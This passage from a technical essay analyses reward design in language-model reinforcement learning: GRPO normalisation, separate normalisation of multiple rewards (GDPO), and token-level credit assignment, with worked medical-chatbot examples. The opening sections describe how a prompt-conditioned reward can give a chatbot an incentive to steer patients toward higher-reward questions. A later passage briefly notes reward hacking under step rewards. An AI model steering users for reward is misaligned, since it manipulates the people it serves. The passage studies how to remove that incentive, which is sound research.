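$$\sum_t \nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x_t)\,\big(G_t-b(x_t)\big)$$

where the baseline $b(x_t)$ depends on the conversation so far but not on the answer $y_t$. Its average contribution at any turn is zero:

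$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\,b(x)=b(x)\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=b(x)\,\nabla 1=0$$

If the candid and evasive answers are equally likely at first, the baseline for the biopsy question is 5.5, so the candid answer has an advantage of −0.5 and the evasive one +0.5. Training makes evasion more common, as it would without a baseline. The second turn has its own baseline of 5 or 2, which affects only the update for the second answer. The first answer still gets credit for the total.

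Subtracting the prompt mean from the reward itself has a different effect because it changes the total. Each second turn now averages zero, whether the patient asks about her notes ($5-5$) or her prognosis ($2-2$). The two first answers average 2, so the candid one totals $+1$ and the evasive one $-1$, and training now favours candour. Developers should therefore check where the subtraction happens. Group normalisation, for example, subtracts a mean but also changes the prompt scale.

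The subtraction works only while the means are up to date. If a developer estimates them once and the chatbot then improves to an average of 7 on notes and 2.5 on prognosis, the adjusted averages become 2 and 0.5. The chatbot can once again gain up to 1.5 in reward by steering patients towards their notes.

Subtracting the mean also has a drawback when it is good to influence the next message. Suppose the chatbot first asks whether the user is a patient or a doctor, and the reply raises the average reward of its next answer from 2 to 4. Subtracting the new mean of 4 cancels this gain, so the question gets no credit for improving the later answer. This is awkward for a prompt-conditioned reward because asking is often the best way to find out which standard applies.

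Zhi-Xuan and colleagues derive the incentive from the form of the objective but do not test it on a trained chatbot. A context-dependent reward is not enough to produce such behaviour. Training also has to credit an answer with rewards from later turns, the users in training (real or simulated) have to respond to steering, and the policy has to discover that steering raises its reward. An experiment could train two chatbots on the same conversations, one with raw rewards and one with each prompt's mean reward subtracted, and compare what their users go on to ask.

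### Preferences that are complete only within a context

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more thorough remedy. The system would rank any two histories against each other if the same contexts occur in both, in the same order and starting at the same times. All other pairs of histories would be incomparable. They adapted this idea from Thornley, who had proposed incomplete preferences as a way to build agents that neither seek nor resist being shut down.

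In the two-turn example, the system would compare different ways of handling a conversation in which the patient asks about her biopsy and then her prognosis. It would not compare these with a conversation that moved on to her notes, so it would have no reason to prefer the conversation that earned 6 to the one that earned 5. No scalar total can represent such preferences, for the same reason that none could represent the patient's attitude to the two letters.

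Subtracting each prompt's mean reward has nearly the same effect as treating histories as incomparable, but is less robust. It makes the chatbot indifferent on average between the two second messages, so any small bonus for answering questions about notes would make it prefer one of them, whereas the same bonus would change nothing if the histories were incomparable.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it remains unclear how to engineer incomplete preferences at scale. One reinforcement learning scheme exists for the shutdown problem, but they note that it may not apply to changes of context. A system without a preference must still act, and they claim only that it would have no reliable tendency to favour some contexts over others. It could still influence users by accident.

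The proposal would also withhold credit for some good behaviour, much as subtracting the mean does. If each user message counts as a new context, an answer complete enough that the patient needs no follow-up belongs to a different class from one that leaves her to ask three more questions. The system therefore could not prefer the complete answer for saving her those questions. A broader definition of context, such as "questions about this diagnosis", would allow that comparison but would also give the system a reason to steer her between questions within the topic.

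Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention two alternatives to incomplete preferences for designing safe systems that work across many contexts. Designers could keep the system uncertain about what it should maximise, or carefully balance the rewards of different contexts against each other. In the simpler setting discussed earlier, training scores each answer on its own, without counting the user's next message, so a chatbot gets no direct reward for steering the conversation.

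## How group normalisation changes a prompt-dependent reward

When training scores each answer on its own, developers often use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the language model writes a group of $G$ responses and a reward model or a checking program scores them. Group normalisation then turns the scores into advantages:

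$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the group.

Suppose we multiply every reward for a prompt by a positive scale $s(x)$ and add an offset $c(x)$. The offset drops out of the numerator, and the scale appears in both the numerator and the denominator:

$$\frac{s(x)\,r_i + c(x) - s(x)\,\bar r - c(x)}{s(x)\,\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

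GRPO therefore removes both the prompt offset and the prompt scale.

### What the division repairs and what it erases

Removing the scale helps when the scale is arbitrary. In the earlier example, the reward gap was 2.94 for a tidy shopping list and 0.41 for a biopsy answer that mentions recurrence, only because labellers agreed more about the lists. If GRPO samples one better and one worse response to each prompt, the advantages are 0.71 and −0.71 for both prompts, so tidiness in the list no longer counts seven times as much as mentioning recurrence. (These advantages use the standard deviation that divides by $G-1$. Dividing by $G$ would give 1 and −1.)

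But the division also removes meaningful differences in scale between prompts. If people reported that a better answer to one prompt is worth 100 points and a better answer to another is worth 0.2, two sampled responses would again get advantages of 0.71 and −0.71 for each prompt. With two responses, the advantages preserve only the ranking. With larger groups, they also preserve the relative spacing, so rewards of 0, 1 and 10 give the same advantages as 0, 0.1 and 1, but different ones from 0, 5 and 10. The division also amplifies noise, because two nearly identical answers with rewards of 2.00 and 2.01 get the same advantages as a good answer and a terrible one.

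Normalisation also changes the trained model's final probabilities. Without it, a larger reward gap gives the better answer higher odds. GRPO normalises the rewards but not the drift penalty, so if the model chooses between two answers, reward gaps of 1 and 3 produce the same updates and the same final odds.

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that dividing by the standard deviation also speeds up training. For tasks where a program marks each answer right or wrong, they prove that the variance of these marks limits how sharply a prompt's pass rate can curve as the model's parameters change. Larger steps are therefore safe where the variance is small, and the division produces larger steps there. Their proof that this gives a better guarantee of convergence assumes that updates for different prompts don't interfere with each other and that the standard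 deviation averages below 0.4 over prompts and training steps (its maximum is 0.5).

In experiments on maths problems, dividing by the standard deviation helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters, mainly in the middle of training, when the variance differed most between prompts. It made no detectable difference to a model with 7 billion parameters. The argument is also weaker for learned reward models, because the standard deviation of their scores depends partly on an arbitrary scale.

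### How a prompt-specific weight cancels

The division can also undo a weight that the developer chose on purpose. Models trained to reason often write far more than a question needs, so developers add a bonus for brevity. Let $c_i$ be a response's correctness, $b_i$ its brevity, and $a(x)$ the weight that brevity should have for prompt $x$. The reward is $r_i = c_i + a(x)\,b_i$. If all the sampled responses are equally correct, the $c_i$ are identical and drop out:

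$$A_i = \frac{a(x)\,(b_i - \bar b)}{a(x)\,\mathrm{std}(b_1,\dots,b_G)} = \frac{b_i - \bar b}{\mathrm{std}(b_1,\dots,b_G)}$$

The weight $a(x)$ has disappeared. For the biopsy question, a system might have learned that brevity matters little to doctors and a lot to patients. Suppose it writes two correct answers for each, a long one with a brevity score of 0 and a short one with a score of 1:

| | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
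|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, $a(x) = 0.1$ | 1 and 1.1 | 1.05 | 0.071 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Patient, $a(x) = 1$ | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |

Any positive weight, however small, has the same effect as a weight of 1, so training pushes the doctor's answers towards brevity as hard as the patient's. A weight of zero would remove that push, because the two rewards would then be equal and both advantages zero.

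Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Overthinker's DIET*, derived this cancellation for a length penalty, which differs from a brevity bonus only in sign. They also worked out what happens when some of the sampled responses are right and others wrong. Let $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_b$ be the standard deviations of correctness and brevity within the group. If the two are unrelated, the advantage contains the brevity difference $b_i - \bar b$ multiplied by

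$$\frac{a(x)}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + a(x)^2\,\sigma_b^2}}$$

With $\sigma_b = 0.5$, this multiplier takes the following values:

| Share of responses that are correct | Doctor, $a(x) = 0.1$ | Patient, $a(x) = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 1.71 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The push towards brevity is weakest on prompts of medium difficulty, where correctness varies most. For the doctor, even with the weight unchanged, the push becomes ten times stronger as the share of correct responses rises from half to all.

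Groups with no variation in correctness are common. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) used about 216,000 maths problems with known solve rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, its $G$ answers are all right or all wrong with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. On average across the problems, this would happen in 44% of groups of 8 and 17% of groups of 64. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples replacements. This would avoid the exact cancellation, but it would also discard whatever the model could learn from those groups about brevity.

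The push has the wrong strength but still the right direction, because among equally correct answers the shorter one should win whenever $a(x)$ is positive. Strength matters because the push competes with the drift penalty, and because the same network answers doctors and patients, so a strong push on one group's prompts can affect the answers to the other's.

To restore the weight, Chen and colleagues normalise correctness and brevity separately and apply the weight afterwards. In the table of biopsy answers, the doctor's advantages would become −0.07 and 0.07, while the patient's would stay at −0.71 and 0.71. They tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, giving brevity more weight on problems that the model usually solved. As responses got shorter during training, accuracy held up better with separate normalisation than with a combined reward. The full method raised average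 accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 48.6% to 50.2% and cut the average response from 10,280 tokens to 6,097. Other parts of the method, such as varying the strength of the penalty over time, also contributed to that gain. But without separate normalisation, the full method performed so badly that the researchers left that version off their chart.

In their scheme the weight is proportional to the share of sampled answers that are correct, so all groups with only correct answers have the same weight anyway. The cancellation affects a weight that depends on who is asking more, because that weight can differ between two prompts even when every answer to both is correct.

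### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, January 2026) proposed much the same remedy for any number of rewards. The paper starts with a task that has two pass/fail rewards and two sampled responses. When the responses' totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2, GRPO gives the same advantages, −0.71 and 0.71. Liu and colleagues argue that when the other response meets neither criterion, a response that meets both should produce a stronger update than a response that meets only one.

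Their method first computes a GRPO-style advantage $A_{k,i}$ for each reward $k$ and takes a weighted sum:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k A_{k,i}, \qquad A_{k,i} = \frac{r_{k,i} - \bar r_k}{\mathrm{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}$$

With equal weights of 1, totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and 1.41, twice the advantages for totals of 0 and 1. A second step divides the sums by their standard deviation over the whole batch of prompts, which keeps the updates from growing as developers add rewards. Without this step, some runs failed to converge. The divisor is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't erase prompt-specific weights.

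Separate normalisation also stops a slight preference from producing a large advantage. Suppose the harsh answer to the frightened patient passes only on accuracy and the vague one only on kindness. If the hospital weights accuracy at 0.51 and kindness at 0.49, GRPO on the weighted total gives the accurate answer an advantage of 0.71, while separate normalisation gives it 0.014.

With equal weights, however, both methods give both answers an advantage of zero. When there are two pass/fail criteria and every response passes exactly one, each response's two normalised scores are opposites and always cancel. Liu and colleagues suggest that their method can separate responses with equal totals, but the scores also cancel in their example, where two responses pass only the first criterion and a third passes only the second.

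In some mixed groups, the method gives different advantages to answers with equal total rewards. Suppose one of four answers is accurate but harsh, two are kind but vague, and the last is neither accurate nor kind. GRPO gives each of the first three an advantage of 0.5. Normalising each criterion separately gives the accurate answer 0.63 and the kind ones 0.37, because accuracy is rarer in this group. Like Rubric Response Theory, the method favours the harder criterion, regardless of which one the patient cares about more.

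Separate normalisation also removes the scale within each criterion. A pair of answers with 100 and 101 words gets the same brevity advantages as a pair with 100 and 1,000 words. A developer who wants criteria with larger ranges to matter more has to give them explicit weights that reflect those ranges.

### Results on tool use, maths and code

In the tool-use experiment, small Qwen models learned to call software tools. They received one reward of 0 or 1 for the format of their output and another from −3 to 3 for the correctness of their calls. Over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 30.2% accuracy and used the correct format 76.3% of the time. With GDPO, it averaged 32.8% and 80.7%. A 3-billion-parameter model improved less, from 39.2% to 40.9% for accuracy and from 81.6% to 82.2% for format.

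Some of this gain may come from reweighting. The correctness reward had a range six times as wide as the format reward, and GDPO puts the two on the same scale. A GRPO run with a larger weight on format would help show how much of the gain comes from distinguishing different combinations of rewards.

Liu and colleagues also tried dropping the standard deviation from GRPO, so that totals of 0 and 1 give different advantages from totals of 0 and 2. Accuracy was 29.3%, close to GRPO's, but the correct format rate was 0%. One possible reason is that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences whenever the larger reward is tied. This cancels a carefully chosen weight for brevity, but it could help a model learn the format, which counted for little in the total.

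For maths, they trained three reasoning models to be correct and to stay within 4,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with the share of responses over the limit in brackets:

| | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
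| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO, but all three models still did worse than before training. Across these models and five benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of fifteen comparisons, equally accurate in one, and less accurate in four, each time by less than one percentage point. GDPO kept more responses within the limit in all fifteen.

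The code results were also mixed. With two rewards, for passing tests and for keeping a correct answer short, GDPO raised the pass rate by 1.1 to 3.3 points on four benchmarks. When Liu and colleagues added a third reward for code that runs without errors, GDPO's pass rate was 0.7 points higher on one benchmark, the same on another, and slightly lower on the other two, but it produced fewer overlong responses and fewer bugs on all four.

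A separate team at Apple tested the same approach on image captions. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, scored captions for precision, coverage and language on continuous scales instead of pass or fail. They trained a 3-billion-parameter vision model with equal weights on the three scores:

| | Correct and complete | Useful for answering questions | Preferred over rival captions |
|---|---|---|---|
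| Untrained | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 |
| GRPO on the total | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 |
| Each reward normalised separately | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 |

Training with GRPO on the total reward made the model worse than no training. This is the strongest result in favour of normalising the rewards separately, though it comes from one model. Ye and colleagues attribute it to the loss of fine distinctions between rewards. The three rewards may also have varied by different amounts. If so, the one that varied most would have dominated the total, and better weights might have reduced the harm.

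### Making one reward depend on another

A model can still learn to earn the easiest reward first when rewards are normalised separately. In the maths experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly all of the length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness later recovered, more so with GDPO.

To give correctness priority, Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. The share of overlong responses hardly changed, and clearly rose only when the weight was 0.25. With GRPO, the cancellation could explain part of this, because the weight on length has no effect when every response in a group is equally correct. But it can't explain everything, because changing the weight had little effect with GDPO either.

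They then gave the length reward only to correct responses. A wrong answer now scores 0 regardless of length, a long correct answer scores 1, and a short correct answer scores 2. In a group of wrong answers, the original length reward would still train the model to give shorter wrong answers, while the conditional reward gives every answer the same score.

For the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, the condition raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, but the share of responses over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO's accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, with 29.2% of its responses over the limit. On the other four benchmarks, the condition changed GDPO's accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 points, while GRPO's fell on three and stayed the same on the fourth. Liu and colleagues found that conditioning prioritised correctness more effectively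 than giving it a larger relative weight. Once the condition was in place, reducing the weight on length steadily weakened adherence to the limit.

Ye and colleagues found a similar benefit when they counted a caption's language score only if its length was between half and twice that of a reference caption. Compared with a gradual length penalty, this raised usefulness from 72.7 to 75.3 and the score against rival captions from −33.0 to −19.0, but slightly reduced correctness and completeness. When they allowed captions up to three times the reference length, the score against rival captions fell to −62.7.

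A conditional reward is a non-linear scalarisation, so a single number can express it. For the biopsy question, a developer could reward a gentle tone only when the answer correctly says that the cells have not spread. With a prompt-conditioned reward, the developer could also vary the condition to suit the prompt. Conditions have an advantage over weights under group normalisation, because if no answer in a group states the diagnosis correctly, tone adds nothing to the reward, and dividing by the standard deviation can't restore its effect.

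### Which prompts get the most weight

Even with one pass/fail reward, the division changes what training maximises. Suppose $k$ of a prompt's $G$ responses are correct, and let $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ be the average directions in parameter space that make the correct and incorrect responses more likely. Bay and Yearick show that GRPO's update for that prompt is exactly

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

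Here $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation, this time computed by dividing by $G$. Each correct response has an advantage of $(1-k/G)/\sigma$ and each incorrect one $-(k/G)/\sigma$. Multiplying each advantage by its response's direction and averaging over the group gives $\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2\sigma}(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$. Since $k(G-k)/G^2 = \sigma^2$, this simplifies to $\sigma(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$. The update is therefore largest when half the responses are correct and zero when they are all correct or all incorrect.

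For large groups, $\sigma$ approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the prompt's pass rate. GRPO then optimises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts instead of the average pass rate. Bay and Yearick credit this result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Raising a pass rate from 5% to 10% adds 0.19 to this objective, while raising one from 50% to 55% adds 0.10. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a variant that does not divide by $\sigma$, optimises the average pass rate.

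Two papers describe the resulting bias in opposite ways. The Dr. GRPO paper says that GRPO gives too much weight to very easy and very hard prompts, while *DisCO* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) says that it neglects those prompts and concentrates on medium ones. Both are right, because they measure different quantities. The Dr. GRPO paper measures how much GRPO values an extra point of pass rate, which is proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and highest at the extremes. *DisCO* measures the factor in front of the contrast between right and wrong answers, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is highest for medium prompts.

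The difference comes from how hard it is to move the pass rate. The contrast must be multiplied by $p(1-p)$ to give the change in the pass rate, so the same contrast moves an extreme pass rate much less than a medium one. The table compares a prompt with a 5% pass rate to one with a 50% pass rate:

| Divide by | Objective | Factor on the contrast, 5% and 50% | Value of extra pass rate, 5% and 50% |
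|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Dr. GRPO) | $p$ | 0.05 and 0.25 | 1 and 1 |
| Standard deviation (GRPO) | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 0.22 and 0.50 | 4.6 and 2 |
| Variance | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 1 and 1 | 21 and 4 |

Dropping the division therefore makes medium prompts dominate the updates more. The medium prompt's factor is 5.3 times the hard prompt's with Dr. GRPO and 2.3 times with GRPO. Li and colleagues say that Dr. GRPO lessens the imbalance. It does reduce the absolute difference between the factors, from 0.28 to 0.20, but it increases their ratio. They removed the factor altogether, which amounts to dividing by the variance. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this made the share of questions that the model always got right rise faster and the share that it always got wrong fall faster.

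Bay and Yearick calculate that, with large groups, problems in the maths collection with pass rates below 10% or above 90% would supply 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. With groups of 8 the effect is smaller, because these extreme prompts often produce groups in which every answer gets the same reward. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, the extreme prompts' share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. The hardest quarter of those prompts reached an average pass rate of 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. Part of that gap may be due to step size, since dividing by a number no larger than 0.5 at least doubles every update unless the learning rate compensates.

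None of these objectives depends on how much a correct answer matters to the person asking. If a developer wants a question about a diagnosis to count for more than a riddle with the same pass rate, increasing the reward for a correct answer won't work with GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the increase. The developer has to multiply the advantage by a weight after that division, or sample the important prompts more often.

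### Where the criteria are combined

Defenders of scalar rewards can object that these repairs concede their main point. GDPO still gives each response a single advantage, and a policy gradient needs nothing more. Rearranging its formula shows how close it is to an ordinary scalar reward. Up to a constant for the group, and before the batch-wide division, the advantage is

$$\sum_k \frac{w_k}{\mathrm{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}\; r_{k,i}$$

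This is a weighted sum of the criterion scores, like many scalar rewards. But the weights depend on the other responses in the group, so a reward model that takes only $x$ and $y$ as input can't compute it. In very large groups, the standard deviations approach values that depend on the prompt and the current policy. A developer could then use a prompt-conditioned reward with those weights and no further division, but would have to keep updating it as the policy changed. The max-min method and the bonuses for sad endings also needed updating as the policy changed.

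The objection therefore holds for the update but not for the reward. Training can reduce the scores to one number per response, but sometimes it must normalise them separately first. This supports a narrower version of Vamplew and colleagues' case for combining the scores inside the agent, because only the training algorithm needs the separate scores, not the finished chatbot.

Most reward models trained on comparisons don't output separate scores. If such a model has learned that brevity matters ten times as much to patients as to doctors, this shows up only in the differences between total rewards, and GRPO can erase it whenever the sampled answers differ in nothing else. Leaving out the division would preserve it. In the biopsy example, the advantages would be −0.05 and 0.05 for the doctor and −0.5 and 0.5 for the patient. But this would also bring back the arbitrary differences in scale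 between shopping lists and biopsy answers, and a developer who has only a single total can't remove those while keeping the difference between doctors and patients.

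## Which part of a response earned the reward

GRPO computes one advantage for a whole response, but a language model writes the response one token at a time. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. The update for one sampled response is therefore

$$A(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}A(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

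where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. The same advantage multiplies the gradient of all $T$ tokens. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write many training methods in this form, with a coefficient that can differ from token to token. In GRPO it doesn't differ, as *Grad2Reward* (2026) points out.

### One sign for the whole answer

Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a patient that her abnormal cells have not spread, then ends with "You should have had this checked years ago." A correct diagnosis is worth 2 points and a kind ending 1. The policy gets each of them right half the time, independently, so the average reward is 1.5:

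| | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, kind ending | 3 | 1.5 |
| Correct diagnosis, cruel ending | 2 | 0.5 |
| Wrong diagnosis, kind ending | 1 | −0.5 |
| Wrong diagnosis, cruel ending | 0 | −1.5 |

The correct but cruel answer has a positive advantage, so its update makes both the diagnosis and the cruel sentence more likely. If the policy were better, with an average reward of 2.5, the same answer would have an advantage of −0.5, and its update would make both less likely.

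Averaging over many samples corrects this. The two answers with cruel endings have advantages of 0.5 and −1.5, which average −0.5, while the two with correct diagnoses average +1. Training therefore discourages cruel endings and encourages correct diagnoses, even though no single update separates the ending from the diagnosis.

Longer responses need more samples. Suppose each of $T$ sentences independently adds $z_s=+1$ or $z_s=-1$ to the reward with equal probability, so the average reward is zero. One response then gives this evidence about sentence $t$:

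$$z_t A = z_t\sum_{s} z_s = 1+\sum_{s\neq t} z_s z_t$$

The 1 is the sentence's own effect. The sum is noise from the other sentences, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{T-1}$. Averaging over $N$ responses divides the noise by $\sqrt N$, so reducing it to half the size of the effect takes $4(T-1)$ responses, which is 4 for a two-sentence answer, 36 for ten sentences and 396 for a hundred. The samples must also include the right comparison. If the policy follows nearly every correct diagnosis with a cruel ending, it rarely writes the correct and kind answer needed to identify the ending as the problem.

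Conditioning the reward on the prompt doesn't help identify which part of a response earned it. If a doctor had asked, the blunt ending might lower the reward by 0.2 points instead of 1, which would change the advantage $A(x,y)$. But the update would still multiply every token's gradient by that one number.

A single final reward can produce different advantages at different tokens if training includes a value model, a network that predicts the final reward from the text so far. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, includes one. In the example, an accurate value model would predict 1.5 at the start and 2.5 after a correct diagnosis, and the cruel ending would bring the reward down to 2. If each part's advantage is the change in predicted reward, the diagnosis gets +1 and the ending −0.5. GRPO saves memory by omitting the value model, but loses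 this way of assigning credit to parts of a response. A value model needs many samples because it learns from whole-response rewards.

### Criteria, positions and words

Critics of the single number propose separate scores for different criteria, separate scores for different positions, or feedback in words. People often confuse these remedies. The correct but cruel answer shows how they differ:

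| | Diagnosis | Last sentence | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Kindness | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The accuracy and kindness scores in the right-hand column, which form a vector reward, show that the answer was unkind but not which sentence was. A method that adds them up before the update, as GDPO does after normalising them, still applies one number to every token. The bottom row gives each position its own number, which can keep the diagnosis and discourage the last sentence but doesn't record why that sentence lost points. A written comment such as "the diagnosis is right, but cut the last sentence" conveys both.

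A vector reward is not scalar, at least until some rule combines its parts into one number. Rewards for individual positions in a response are still scalar in the usual reinforcement learning sense, because the agent receives one number at each step and tries to increase the total. Silver and colleagues' pebble collector receives its rewards this way. Written feedback replaces a scalar reward only if training uses no score alongside it.

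### Rewards for sentences and spans

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, distinguished the position of a reward from its criterion, and their first experiment varied only the position. They trained GPT-2 to continue sentences that tend to elicit toxic text, with the toxicity detector Perspective as the source of reward. One version of the model received a reward for the finished text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the resulting fall in toxicity:

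$$r_j = P(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - P(y_1,\dots,y_j)$$

$P$ is the detector's score for the text so far. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the reward for the finished text plus a constant, so both versions rank complete texts identically.

Sentence rewards still reduced toxicity more than the whole-text reward. The researchers sampled four continuations per prompt and recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic one. That score averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the whole-text reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards, which also kept the text more fluent. Both versions used PPO with a value model, so sentence rewards provided useful information that the value model had not learned. The texts were short, at most 48 tokens, and the detector had to score each one several times.

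In a second experiment, on answering questions from reference passages, annotators marked irrelevant phrases, false sentences and missing information. Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. Missing information has no position in the answer, so the language model received that reward at the end. Annotators rated the resulting answers better overall than those from a model trained on ordinary preferences in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5%, and equal in the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of the reward's position, because the two language models learned from different labels. Both kinds of label took about six minutes per question to collect.

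Position labels can also be incomplete. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked, marking an average of 4.7 disliked passages per response but only 0.5 liked ones. They did not have to label everything, so an unmarked passage may be good, bad or neutral. If an annotator highlights only the cruel sentence in a response that also gives a diagnosis, the policy gets no label indicating that the diagnosis was worth keeping.

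More detailed rewards can also give a policy more errors to exploit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) review work on reasoning tasks in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* and find that scoring each step often helps to select among finished solutions. The benefit is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards can work better because step rewards are noisier and prone to severe reward hacking.

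### From rubrics to tokens

A rubric score shows whether a response meets each criterion, but not which words decided it. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains a separate model to estimate how relevant each token is to each criterion. It multiplies that relevance by +1 if the response meets the criterion and −1 if it doesn't, then normalizes the resulting values across the response's tokens by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

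Suppose the biopsy answer fails on kindness, and the tokens in its last sentence, a fifth of the total, have a relevance of 0.9 while the others have 0.1. The tokens in the last sentence each get a credit of −2, and the others get +0.5. The others get positive credit only because the method subtracts the mean, since failing one criterion is no evidence that the other sentences are good. The method therefore adds the token credits, at half weight, to the usual advantage for the whole response.

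Across three small models, assigning credit to tokens by learned relevance met every constraint in a prompt an average of 2.5 percentage points more often than the best training with whole-response rewards. It used 8.5% more computing time. On IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, one Qwen model followed every instruction in 83.0% of prompts with equal credit for all tokens and 85.2% with learned relevance. Random relevance scores reduced this to 70.4%, so badly placed credit can be worse than equal credit.

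Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, measured how often a single advantage conflicts with a rubric's verdicts. In 54.6% of responses to medical questions, the sign of the advantage was opposite to the credit for at least one criterion. Their remedy first computes a credit $A_j$ for each criterion and then spreads it over the tokens:

$$A_j=\frac{w_j\,(q_j-\bar q_j)}{\sum_k w_k},\qquad A_t=\sum_j A_j\,\omega_{j,t}$$

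$q_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, $\bar q_j$ is the share of the group that meets it, and $w_j$ is its weight (positive in this example). To find the token weights $\omega_{j,t}$, the method compares the policy's next-token predictions with and without the criterion in the prompt. Tokens where the predictions change more get larger weights, and the weights average 1 over the response.

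If we leave out the division by total weight, the correct but cruel answer gets credits of +1 for accuracy and −0.5 for kindness. Suppose the diagnosis and the cruel last sentence each make up a fifth of the tokens, and each criterion has a weight of 4 on its own sentence and 0.25 elsewhere. Tokens in the diagnosis get $4\times1-0.25\times0.5=3.875$, those in the last sentence get $0.25\times1-4\times0.5=-1.75$, and the others get 0.125. The average over all tokens is still 0.5, but the cruel sentence now has a negative advantage. Even if the two credits cancelled, so that GRPO gave the answer an advantage of zero, its sentences could still get useful updates.

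Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge:

| Training | Average on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3 |
| Same advantage for every token | 60.3 |
| Credit spread by criterion | 64.5 |
| One set of token weights for all criteria | 61.7 |
| Credit spread by criterion, then moved to random tokens | 53.1 |

Moving the credit to random tokens caused a drop of 11.4 points without changing the sizes of the advantages, which is strong evidence that their placement matters. On medical questions, the model trained with uniform credit met 36.7% of the criteria that the original model had failed, and the model trained with the new method met 46.3%. Accuracy also rose on MedQA, a medical exam with fixed answers, from 73.8% with uniform credit to 77.6% with the new method, which suggests that the policy did not just learn to please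 its judge.

In this method, the rubric determines where credit goes, and the verdicts determine whether it is positive or negative. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) recommends a similar division for generating web applications, with a global score to compare the responses and local evidence to direct the update. *Using Experience Twice* (2026) relies more on the policy's predictions. It raises a token's advantage if the token becomes more likely when the policy is given a rubric, and lowers it if the token becomes less likely. That could discourage the cruel sentence without a verdict on it, but could also discourage a good sentence merely because the policy gave it a low probability.

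### Feedback in words

Written feedback can identify the cruel sentence and suggest a replacement. But users seldom supply a critique before the first answer, so training on critiques has to improve answers written without them. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts improved the second attempt but did little for the first.

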